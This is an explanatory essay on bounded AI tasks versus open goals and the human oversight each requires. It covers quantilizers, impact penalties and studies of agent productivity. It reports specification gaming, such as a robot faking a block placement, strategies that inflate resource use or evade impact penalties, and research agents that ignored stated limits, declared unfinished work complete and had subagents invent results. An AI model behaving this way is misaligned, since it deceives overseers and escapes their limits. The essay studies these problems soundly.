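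Limits on power follow less directly from the size of the task. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, because more ability always serves an open goal. A task-based AI needs only enough ability for its task, but Yudkowsky concedes that it would not automatically refrain from improving itself. He claims only that developers could in principle limit it if they solved the safety problems involved. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that such a system should consult the user before it develops new technology or takes over new resources. The product descriptions require only permission to edit 40 text fields. Curing a disease may require laboratories, money and staff, so a system limited to the power it needs could still have a great deal.

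A task that ends also leaves less time for a misreading to do damage, but the agent's effects can outlast its work. If the shop's agent has scheduled a month of advertisements, they will keep running after it is switched off. In Arbital's example, someone presses an AI's abort button while it is halfway through building tiny self-operating machines, and the machines have to stop too. The article therefore suggests an "abortable" plan, which the system can at any moment convert fairly quickly into one with little impact on the world.

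Yudkowsky's last reason is that explaining to an AI what it means to "cure cancer" without killing patients or causing other harm, though difficult, may be simpler than explaining everything that matters to people. This assumes that users can find valuable tasks that can be described this way. In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano doubts that the description is much simpler. He does not see how a system could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm, and a system that can predict that already knows much of what the user values. Yudkowsky replies that a cautious system could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society.

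He thinks it is more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty may be in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going from tasks to a sovereign adds perhaps 1%. These are judgements about machines that nobody has built. The burrito argument looks right for present-day agents, because the shop owner could write down on one page what she wants from a product description, but not what she wants from her life.

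Even he considers the gain modest, a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also points to a disadvantage, which is that an obedient system tempts its users to misuse it. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, when the people involved may not yet have unusual power over others. With a task-based AI, it recurs with every order. None of the four reasons addresses this problem, because they all concern an AI that might misread its user's wishes, whereas this danger comes from an AI that correctly understands a bad order and carries it out.

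### How a finished task can still go wrong

Even a task that looks bounded, such as "paint one car pink," can give a system a reason to keep adding safeguards. Suppose the system scores 1 if a car is pink at the end and 0 if not. Its expected score is then the probability that the car is pink, which never quite reaches 1. After one coat of paint it might be 99%. A second camera, in case the first is faulty, might raise it to 99.9%, and a guard to keep vandals away, to 99.99%. Each step raises the expected score a little, and the score does not subtract the cost of cameras and guards. Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, which uses every resource it has to make sure of the number.

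Limiting an AI system's goal therefore doesn't limit the effort it puts into that goal. A task is bounded in the technical sense only if the system gains nothing from further effort once it is confident enough that it has succeeded, and if its resource use and side effects are also limited. The system must also be unable to escape those limits by building or hiring another system that tries harder.

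The simplest way to set such a level is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Bostrom suggested it but acknowledged its flaw, which is that the threshold rules out plans that are too weak but not those that are far too strong. Suppose a system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and will accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would pass. A satisficing system might also build a maximising one, since that too would meet the threshold.

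Small tasks can also be poorly defined. A commenter on Arbital recounts a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team taught a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to make that happen. The robot held the block where it looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot, although it was far away. The commenter believes that the team fixed this by giving the robot data about its joint positions. The case shows a benefit of bounded tasks, since a person could see the block, notice the mistake and correct the definition the same day.

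### Choosing from what people would do

Researchers call the missing property mild optimisation, which means that the system does the job well and then stops looking for something better. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed formalising it with a design called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

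The shop owner could collect 1,000 plans that competent shop managers might draw up for the next week. An agent would rank them by predicted profit and choose at random among the best ten (*q* = 0.01). It would never choose a strange plan that no manager had thought of, however profitable that plan looked.

The guarantee rests on one fact. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Because the quantilizer takes a slice of size *q* and scales it up to a whole, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that *a* does, which is zero or more and which the stated goal may ignore completely. Then

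expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of acting as people would. The bound holds even if nobody knows what *c* is. If the expected harm of the trusted distribution is 0.001, the bounds are as follows.

| Fraction *q* | Largest multiple of the baseline | Upper bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 | 0.001 |
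| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 plans would ruin the shop. A plan drawn at random from all of them has a one in 1,000 chance of being ruinous. If the ruinous plans are spread evenly through the ranking, a plan drawn from the top 1% has the same chance. In the worst case, all 100 are among the 1,000 plans in the top 1%, and the chance rises to one in ten. The worst case is worth taking seriously because plans often score well on a stated measure by sacrificing something the measure leaves out.

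MIRI reports that no other strategy that limits cost in this way does better. The design may also avoid the problem with satisficing, because people rarely build a maximiser to do an ordinary task, so the trusted distribution gives that action very little weight.

The same inequality limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If ordinary behaviour solves a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 solves it at most one time in 10,000. This cap hardly matters for a week of shop management, which competent people already do well, but it is a severe limit on research that nobody has managed to do. Taylor and colleagues identify this as the main problem. The designer needs a distribution whose top 1% probably contains a solution but that is still safe to sample from at random.

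MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the shop's agent draws a new plan each week, and each draw carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over a 13-week quarter is about 75%, assuming the draws are independent, compared with about 1.3% for plain imitation. The bound weakens even faster where harm comes from a combination of actions, because two draws can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under imitation. The owner could have the agent draw one plan for the whole quarter instead, but then she needs a trusted distribution of quarterly plans, and records of those are scarcer.

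Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. He splits true performance into the stated reward and an implicit reward, which covers everything else that matters. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the implicit reward has a ceiling, so that what the stated reward omits can do unlimited harm but only limited good. Without a ceiling, large unseen benefits of some actions may offset large unseen harms of others, and choosing only among the actions with the highest stated reward can keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case only plain imitation has a guarantee. The owner would face this problem if some of her managers' habits, such as greeting regular customers by name, did good that never showed up in profits.

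Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car between two hills earned reward for moving to the right, but its real task was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the aim was to travel without falling. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each environment.

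In all three, a system trained only to maximise the faulty reward scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse with the car and at pinball, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee. Carey's systems had to learn the trusted distribution from samples, which adds errors not covered by the theory. On this limited evidence, staying close to human behaviour prevents gaming fairly reliably, but the extra gain from picking the best of that behaviour is uncertain.

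### Penalties on side effects

Designers could instead let the system pursue the goal freely and penalize it for its effect on everything else. Taylor and colleagues use the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and should not strip the neighbouring houses for materials. The designers could penalize that particular act, but they cannot list every such act in advance, so they would like a general measure of impact.

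One proposal penalises a system's plan by comparing two predicted futures. The designers pick a set of features that summarise the state of the world. The system predicts what these features would be if it carried out its plan, and what they would be if it followed a "null" policy, such as doing nothing. The further apart the two predictions are, the larger the penalty.

This measure does not separate intended effects from unintended ones. When a family moves into a new house, the changes to its life and to the local economy all count as impact, so the system could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows causally from achieving the goal. That would allow the family to move in, but it would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, and it would still penalise spending money on bricks. They propose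 asking the operator about such cases, which returns part of the work to a human.

Arbital lists stranger ways to lower an impact penalty. A powerful system might freeze everything in its reach to prevent change, alter people's brains so they do not notice what it has done, or cancel the good effects of its task. It would also try as hard as possible to reduce its impact, so mild optimisation would need to apply to the penalty itself.

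The shop owner can largely avoid these difficulties. Better descriptions should bring more orders, packing and returns, and she does not want her agent to minimise any of them. Because she knows in advance what the job involves, she can limit what the agent can edit instead of measuring its impact.

### Projects that nobody can specify step by step

Much of the most valuable work lacks that property. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) base an argument on this point that is directly relevant to bounded tasks. They wrote the paper at MIRI but present the views as their own. It considers AI that could do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

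Barnett and Gillen point out that a person can ask for a cake by giving exact instructions, or by naming the cake and leaving the method to the baker. People can ask for a cure for cancer only in the second way, because nobody knows the steps. They can state the criterion for success, for example a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The obstacles are also varied and unpredictable, so no one can prepare a response to each in advance. A system that succeeds anyway must work out strategies as it goes and have some way to recognise which of them lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen conclude that it will behave, at least approximately, as if it were pursuing that outcome.

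Such a system would also have to learn facts and skills that nobody had at the start. A person could direct that learning, but would need to understand the scientific problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge. Barnett and Gillen call this "a big efficiency hit". If every line of research has to wait until a person understands it, including the lines that fail, the research will not go much faster than if people did it themselves. Some knowledge also looks useful only in hindsight. Biologists learned that certain squid have unusually large nerve fibres, which later let Hodgkin and Huxley put electrodes inside one and discover how nerves carry signals. If the person approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is directing its own learning, although the person might still block something obviously harmful.

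Barnett and Gillen have in mind a thirtyfold acceleration of research, in which the AI does about 97% of the work. But if human direction takes a tenth of the time the project would need without AI, and the rest has to wait for it, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if the AI's share takes no time.

Christiano fears that human effort would grow even faster, increasing exponentially rather than, say, a hundredfold. In his comments on Arbital, he objects that a system which takes its objectives from people needs human input for every medium-term and long-term decision. People may need help from AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems need further human decisions in turn.

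Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can be both safe and economically useful at tasks such as relatively simple programming, and that keeping a person in the loop is little burden for some tasks. Their argument also leaves a gap, because many parts of a project may have clear instructions and a clear end even if people can specify the whole only by its outcome. Most employees of the Manhattan Project did narrow jobs, and many did not know what they were helping to build. But somebody had to divide the work, and redivide it whenever the science changed.

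### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about the future of AI, argues for dividing large projects among many AI services with bounded jobs. In a search for a cancer treatment, one service might summarise the literature, another suggest compounds, another design experiments and another check the designs for errors. None of them would have the goal of curing cancer. If one service misread its task, the mistake would show up in its output, where people or other services could catch it before anyone relied on it.

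Drexler does not claim that dividing work into bounded tasks prevents every danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking for granted that concerns about agents are important. The same post points out that if people know how to build well-behaved general systems, they can probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. Dividing the work does not stop someone else from combining the services and giving the result an open goal.

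The planning service poses a particular difficulty. Suppose it must find the best plan for a project within the resources of the person in charge. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the AI itself is one of those resources, possibly the most effective one. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI run the project. The person can refuse only by choosing a plan that looks worse.

The essayist Gwern expects people to stop refusing to let AI act for itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against confining AI to calculation and prediction while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern thinks such tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn how to learn. An agent can try something, see what happens and decide what to find out next, while a tool works with the information someone gives it.

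Agents also save the time spent waiting for people. If the shop's agent makes 200 small decisions a day and each takes ten seconds, it finishes in 33 minutes. If it has to wait 15 minutes for the owner on each decision before starting the next, a day's decisions take 50 hours. A competitor whose agent does not wait could change its prices several times before hers changed them once.

Speed is a reason to let agents act without approval, but they can do so without having open goals. Trading firms already use programs that buy and sell faster than any person could follow, under strict limits on what and how much they may trade. Drexler's services could work the same way. Gwern's argument is strongest against tools that never act, and weaker against systems that act freely within a narrow task. It remains unclear whether competition would also push firms to widen the task.

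There is some pressure in that direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that training systems to be more effective also tends to make them more agentic, whether or not the engineers want that.

A race is avoidable despite this pressure. Arbital's warning that operations without oversight would outcompete the rest applied to a world without coordination, and coordination is possible. Drug companies could sell new medicines sooner if they skipped clinical trials, but the law requires trials of all of them, so none falls behind by running them. Companies also hold back for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These restraints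 are weaker where competitors work under different governments, or where a company uses an AI internally and no regulator sees it. The pressure also depends on how much a firm gains from handing an entire project to an AI, and until recently there was little evidence about that gain for research.

### Whole research questions for agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agents could not look up the answers because neither paper was public. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these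 questions. They wrote the assignments without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The assignment was bounded because it had limits on time and money and would end with a finished paper, but it kept much of the freedom of an open goal because the agent had to choose the method, the data and the claim.

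The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault that the researchers had to repair. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The papers themselves failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1. Both agents began with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but rejected them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data and settled for something less ambitious. The agent that was supposed to design a detector tried several approaches without success, then in effect switched to a question it could answer and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".

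AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over, although they had the time and money to do so. They also followed many of their instructions only loosely.

| What the researchers set | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged it sufficient | One settled on a method after 5 hours; the other committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
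| A $3,000 budget, with encouragement to use what was left | Both spent less than half |
| A limit of nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth |
| One credit for the best available AI reviewer | Only one of the two agents used it |

Limits stated in words were thus unreliable even when the agents had acknowledged them earlier. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions faded as the software condensed the agents' long working records. An end point is also useful only if the agent can tell whether it has reached it, and these agents judged that poorly, though their error was the opposite of the car painter's. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

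However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs or code that either agent had hidden or distorted data to make its paper more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case.

To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the researchers gave the detection question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system. It used real data that had changed over time, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its work added nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper.

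With only two questions and a handful of runs, the study can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens or whether it occurs in other kinds of research. The graders could have been harsh because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. However, the agents' own AI reviewer, which had no rival paper of its own, also never accepted a draft. Some of the researchers who led the study disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team released the reviews so that others could judge. The team could not properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, and newer models may do better.

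The study also lacks the most important comparison here, in which agents would get the same questions as bounded tasks under a researcher's direction. Its results fit Drexler's proposal in one respect, because the agents did well at the parts of the work with a clear test of success. They also fit Barnett and Gillen's argument, because the rest of the work required judgement that nobody could have written down in advance. A laboratory that leaves that judgement to its own researchers loses little for now, because the agents' judgement was not good enough to use, but it will lose more as the agents improve.

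It also took only a few decisions to ruin the two papers. Each agent chose unsuitable data, abandoned its best ideas within hours and carried on after its reviewers had rejected the approach. A researcher who checked the work at those three points might have changed the outcome in far less time than it would take to check hundreds of experiments.

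## The human work that each choice leaves

To save those two papers, a researcher would have had to read enough of the agents' work to see that it was going wrong. Such checking is only one of the five parts of oversight work, and the shop owner may have to do all five under either assignment, but in different proportions.

| Kind of work | Thirty small tasks | One goal of higher profit |
|---|---|---|
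| Specifying | Choose and describe each task | State the goal, then think through its limits |
| Answering | Short questions about details | Questions about priorities |
| Approving | Little, if the agent can only edit text | Prices, orders, payments, letters to suppliers |
| Checking | Read each result | Reconstruct three months of decisions |
| Repairing | Correct or replace a text | Win back customers, renegotiate contracts |

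The work of specifying and checking grows with the number of tasks, because the owner must describe and inspect each one separately. Thirty tasks take roughly thirty times as long as one, less whatever time she saves by reusing instructions. The work of answering questions, approving actions and repairing mistakes depends more on how broad the goal is. A broad goal involves more of her unstated wishes and more kinds of action, and a mistake can spread further before she finds it. Each check also takes longer when the goal is broad. A question takes up more of her time than the minute needed to answer it, because it interrupts other work, and if she needs another agent's help with the answer, that agent may have questions too.

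### Expected time for one job

A simple rule gives the expected human time for one delegated job:

*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Here *s* is the time to specify the job, *r* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the result is usable, and *H* the time the person would need to do the job herself. Time spent on questions can be counted in *s*, and time spent on approvals in *r*. The last term covers repair, assuming she redoes the whole job if the result is unusable.

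Suppose a job would take the owner 120 minutes. She needs 10 minutes to specify it and 20 to check the result, which is usable 70% of the time. Otherwise, she does the job herself. Her expected time is 10 + 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes, so delegating saves her 54 minutes on average. If checking takes 60 minutes and only 40% of results are usable, her expected time is 10 + 60 + 0.6 × 120 = 142 minutes, so doing the job herself would be faster.

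Delegation saves time only if *p* is greater than (*s* + *r*)/*H*. The agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time in the first case and more than 58% in the second. Longer checks add time to every attempt and also raise the success rate the agent needs.

The rule assumes that the owner's check always gives the right verdict. If she accepts a bad result, repairing it later usually takes more work. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt neither helps nor harms her. But a poor draft may still save her some typing, and a wrong order to a supplier is one she has to cancel. There are also jobs she cannot do herself, such as preparing accounts under foreign tax law. In that case, *H* is the time it takes her to find and instruct an accountant, and she may not be able to check the agent's work at all.

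### What reviewing and redoing cost in practice

*GDPval*, by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used nearly the same rule to estimate how much time AI could save professionals. Experts in 44 occupations contributed tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's result with a professional's without being told which was which. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to assess a model's result.

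The expected time with one attempt by the model was *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time, *w* is how often the reviewer preferred the model's work, and *H* is the time the professional takes to do the task from scratch. The professional did so if the model's work fell short. In a second version, the professional could keep asking the model for new attempts until one was good enough.

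| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up, model's time alone | Speed-up, one attempt with review | Speed-up, repeated attempts with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as a professional, but the time professionals spent reviewing and redoing its work reduced the overall speed gain to 12%. A task that took 404 minutes without AI took about 360 with it. GPT-4o made the professionals slower, and repeated attempts slowed them further because they had to keep reviewing bad work.

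These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would succeed more often. But if review still takes 109 minutes, even a model that always succeeds can make the professional at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109). A larger speedup requires making the results quicker to check or leaving some of them unchecked.

The estimates for 2025 may be too low, because they count a model's work as a failure unless the reviewer rated it better than the professional's. Other experts who looked at the losing GPT-5 results most often called them acceptable but subpar, and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, the expected time would fall to roughly 185 minutes, a little under half of the original. Accepting subpar work may be fine for a shop's product descriptions, but not for surgery.

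The estimates may be too high in other respects. They leave out *s*, since each prompt already contained the full context of the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out what it needed to know. The estimates also leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the losing GPT-5 results were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

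The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their success rate declined steadily as tasks got longer. Smaller tasks can therefore raise *p* as well as reduce *r*, although the owner has to specify more of them.

### Writing instructions for an AI

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied the work of specifying a task, which GDPval leaves out. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all experienced users of long-running AI tools, to choose a project that would keep a new team member busy for a few months. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing a description of the project for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. Some wrote for the colleague first and others for the AI first.

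The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for the colleague. Petridis et al. compare the instructions for the colleague to a compass, because they give a direction and leave the route open, and those for the AI to railway tracks. All 16 participants told the AI in detail what to produce, and half told it where to look for information. One, who was planning a home renovation, listed San Francisco's building and planning departments, historical records of the neighbourhood, and social media posts by people with first-hand experience.

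Many participants also told the AI when to stop and report. One designer wanted a briefing at least once a day on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. A researcher writing to a colleague suggested they talk at their next meeting in two weeks. Some participants hoped the check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up with it.

The participants expected an AI to follow the words of a request and miss its purpose. One worried that if he told an AI to "use a database", it would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to work out that the project needed something simple. Others thought an AI would pick one reading of an unclear request and carry on without asking.

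The study records what people believe an AI needs, which may differ from what it does need. Nobody ran the instructions on an AI, and the participants pictured models from 2025. Distrust is also not the only reason the AI's version was longer. Participants kept the colleague's version short partly because they considered a person's attention valuable and assumed that a colleague already knew the field. An owner could write some of that background once and reuse it for every task, so later tasks would take less work to specify than the first.

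Participants wanted an AI that would question the request before starting work. Petridis and colleagues suggest that it could also produce an early rough draft, which would move some of the work from specifying to checking. The shop owner may find it hard to describe the tone she wants but recognise it at once in a sample. Earlier research on crowdsourcing, in which people hire strangers online for small jobs, similarly found that those hiring often discovered what they wanted only when they saw the first wrong answers.

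### Thirty tasks or one goal

The owner can use the same kind of sum to compare her two choices. The numbers are invented. Suppose she divides the quarter's work into 30 bounded tasks, such as rewriting a page or comparing two suppliers' prices. Each takes her three minutes to specify and three to check, and one in five fails and takes her another 20 minutes to redo. She spends an average of 3 + 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 minutes per task, or 300 minutes in all.

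Alternatively, she tells the agent to raise profit, and spends 120 minutes specifying the goal and checking the outcome. If the agent has misread her, she spends another 400 minutes on repairs, such as apologising to customers and reversing orders. If *q* is the chance of a misreading, her expected time is 120 + 400*q* minutes, which is less than 300 only if *q* is below 45%.

| Chance that the open goal fails | Expected time, open goal | Expected time, 30 bounded tasks |
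|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 30% | 240 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 45% | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 60% | 360 minutes | 300 minutes |

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If repair takes 1,200 minutes instead of 400, the open goal saves time only while the chance of failure is below 15%. The threshold is also 15% if the bounded tasks take six minutes each instead of ten. But the owner also has to decide which 30 tasks are worth doing. If that takes her two hours, the bounded tasks take 420 minutes in total, and the open goal is quicker up to a 75% chance of failure. This planning is easy to forget in the comparison because it happens before the agent starts.

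The owner's time is also less predictable with the open goal. At a 30% chance of failure, her expected time is 240 minutes, but she will spend either 120 or 520. With 30 separate tasks whose failures are independent, her total will be between 220 and 380 minutes about 96% of the time. That range is easier to plan around, and she learns from the early failures while most of the work is still to come.

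The sum covers only her time. She may also lose money and customers if the AI fails at a profit goal, so an open goal that saves hours on average can still be a bad choice. But a successful profit goal may earn her more than 30 tasks she picked herself, especially if she picked badly.

### How many agents one person can supervise

While one agent works, the owner can start another. Researchers in human-robot interaction have measured the limits of this. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use, as a measure of a robot's autonomy, its "neglect time", the time it can work without a person's attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood define fan-out as the number of robots one user can operate at once.

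If an agent works unattended for *N* minutes and then needs a person for *I* minutes, it takes up *I*/(*N* + *I*) of her time. The number of agents she can supervise is therefore

(*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1.

If each agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of her attention, she can handle 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. Each agent needs her once every 15 minutes, and five three-minute turns fill that time. The formula adds one to count the agent she is dealing with.

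Five is an upper limit because it leaves the owner no time for anything else and assumes that the agents come to her one after another. If two stop at once, one has to wait. She also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. She might choose to run fewer agents and spend the rest of her time on her own work. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a related measure, neglect tolerance, to work out how much of this free time a person can use.

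Letting agents work unattended for longer raises fan-out only if the time a person spends on each agent grows more slowly than the time it works alone. If each agent works for 60 minutes at a time and still needs three minutes of attention, the owner can supervise 21 agents. But if an hour's work takes 15 minutes to check, she can supervise only five, the same number as before. An open goal lets an agent run for longer but also leaves more decisions to check at the end, so it does not necessarily let her run more agents.

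In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an arrangement in which people decide what needs to be done and several agents take on bounded pieces of it. It reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday among its own researchers, and warns that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. To calculate fan-out, one would also need to know how much of a person's time each agent takes up.

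### Trials with experienced programmers

Programmers have used agents longer and more heavily than most other workers, so the best field evidence comes from them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers worked on real tasks in mature projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

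METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new group took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR believes the true gain is larger, because the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also paid them $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made the problem worse. METR considers the result very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

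The time people spend on oversight is also hard to measure. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to report how long the task had taken. A task may take two hours from start to finish but only 20 minutes of a person's attention. The expected-time rule uses the 20 minutes, so timing the whole task would overstate the human work.

People's own estimates of how much time they save are not conclusive either. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents reported a median speed-up of three times and an increase in the value of their work of between 1.4 and two times (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier gaps between how productive people felt and how productive they were.

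### Code that people have to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows where the work shifted when programmers did speed up. The study followed 802 programmers across a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests.

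The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, a smaller rise than in the raw figures. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

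Reviewing did not speed up to match. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
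| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many requests without comment. The company thus closed the gap mostly by moving review to AI. This saved human time, but partly by dropping checks that people used to make.

The effect of this on quality is unclear. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring data from Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review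 time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. This trend cannot prove that AI caused the bugs, but the data cover many more workplaces than the study of one company with generous AI budgets.

### From code to finished products

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub through all of these steps. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. They found that the gains from using AI shrank at every step.

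| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure covers tools that complete code and agents that work alongside a programmer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly.

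Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. When an agent does the work of a stage, the usable output is the smaller of what the agent produces and what people have time to review.

How much of a gain survives each stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means that the two inputs need each other. The researchers' estimate is 0.25. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

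(*θA*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3),

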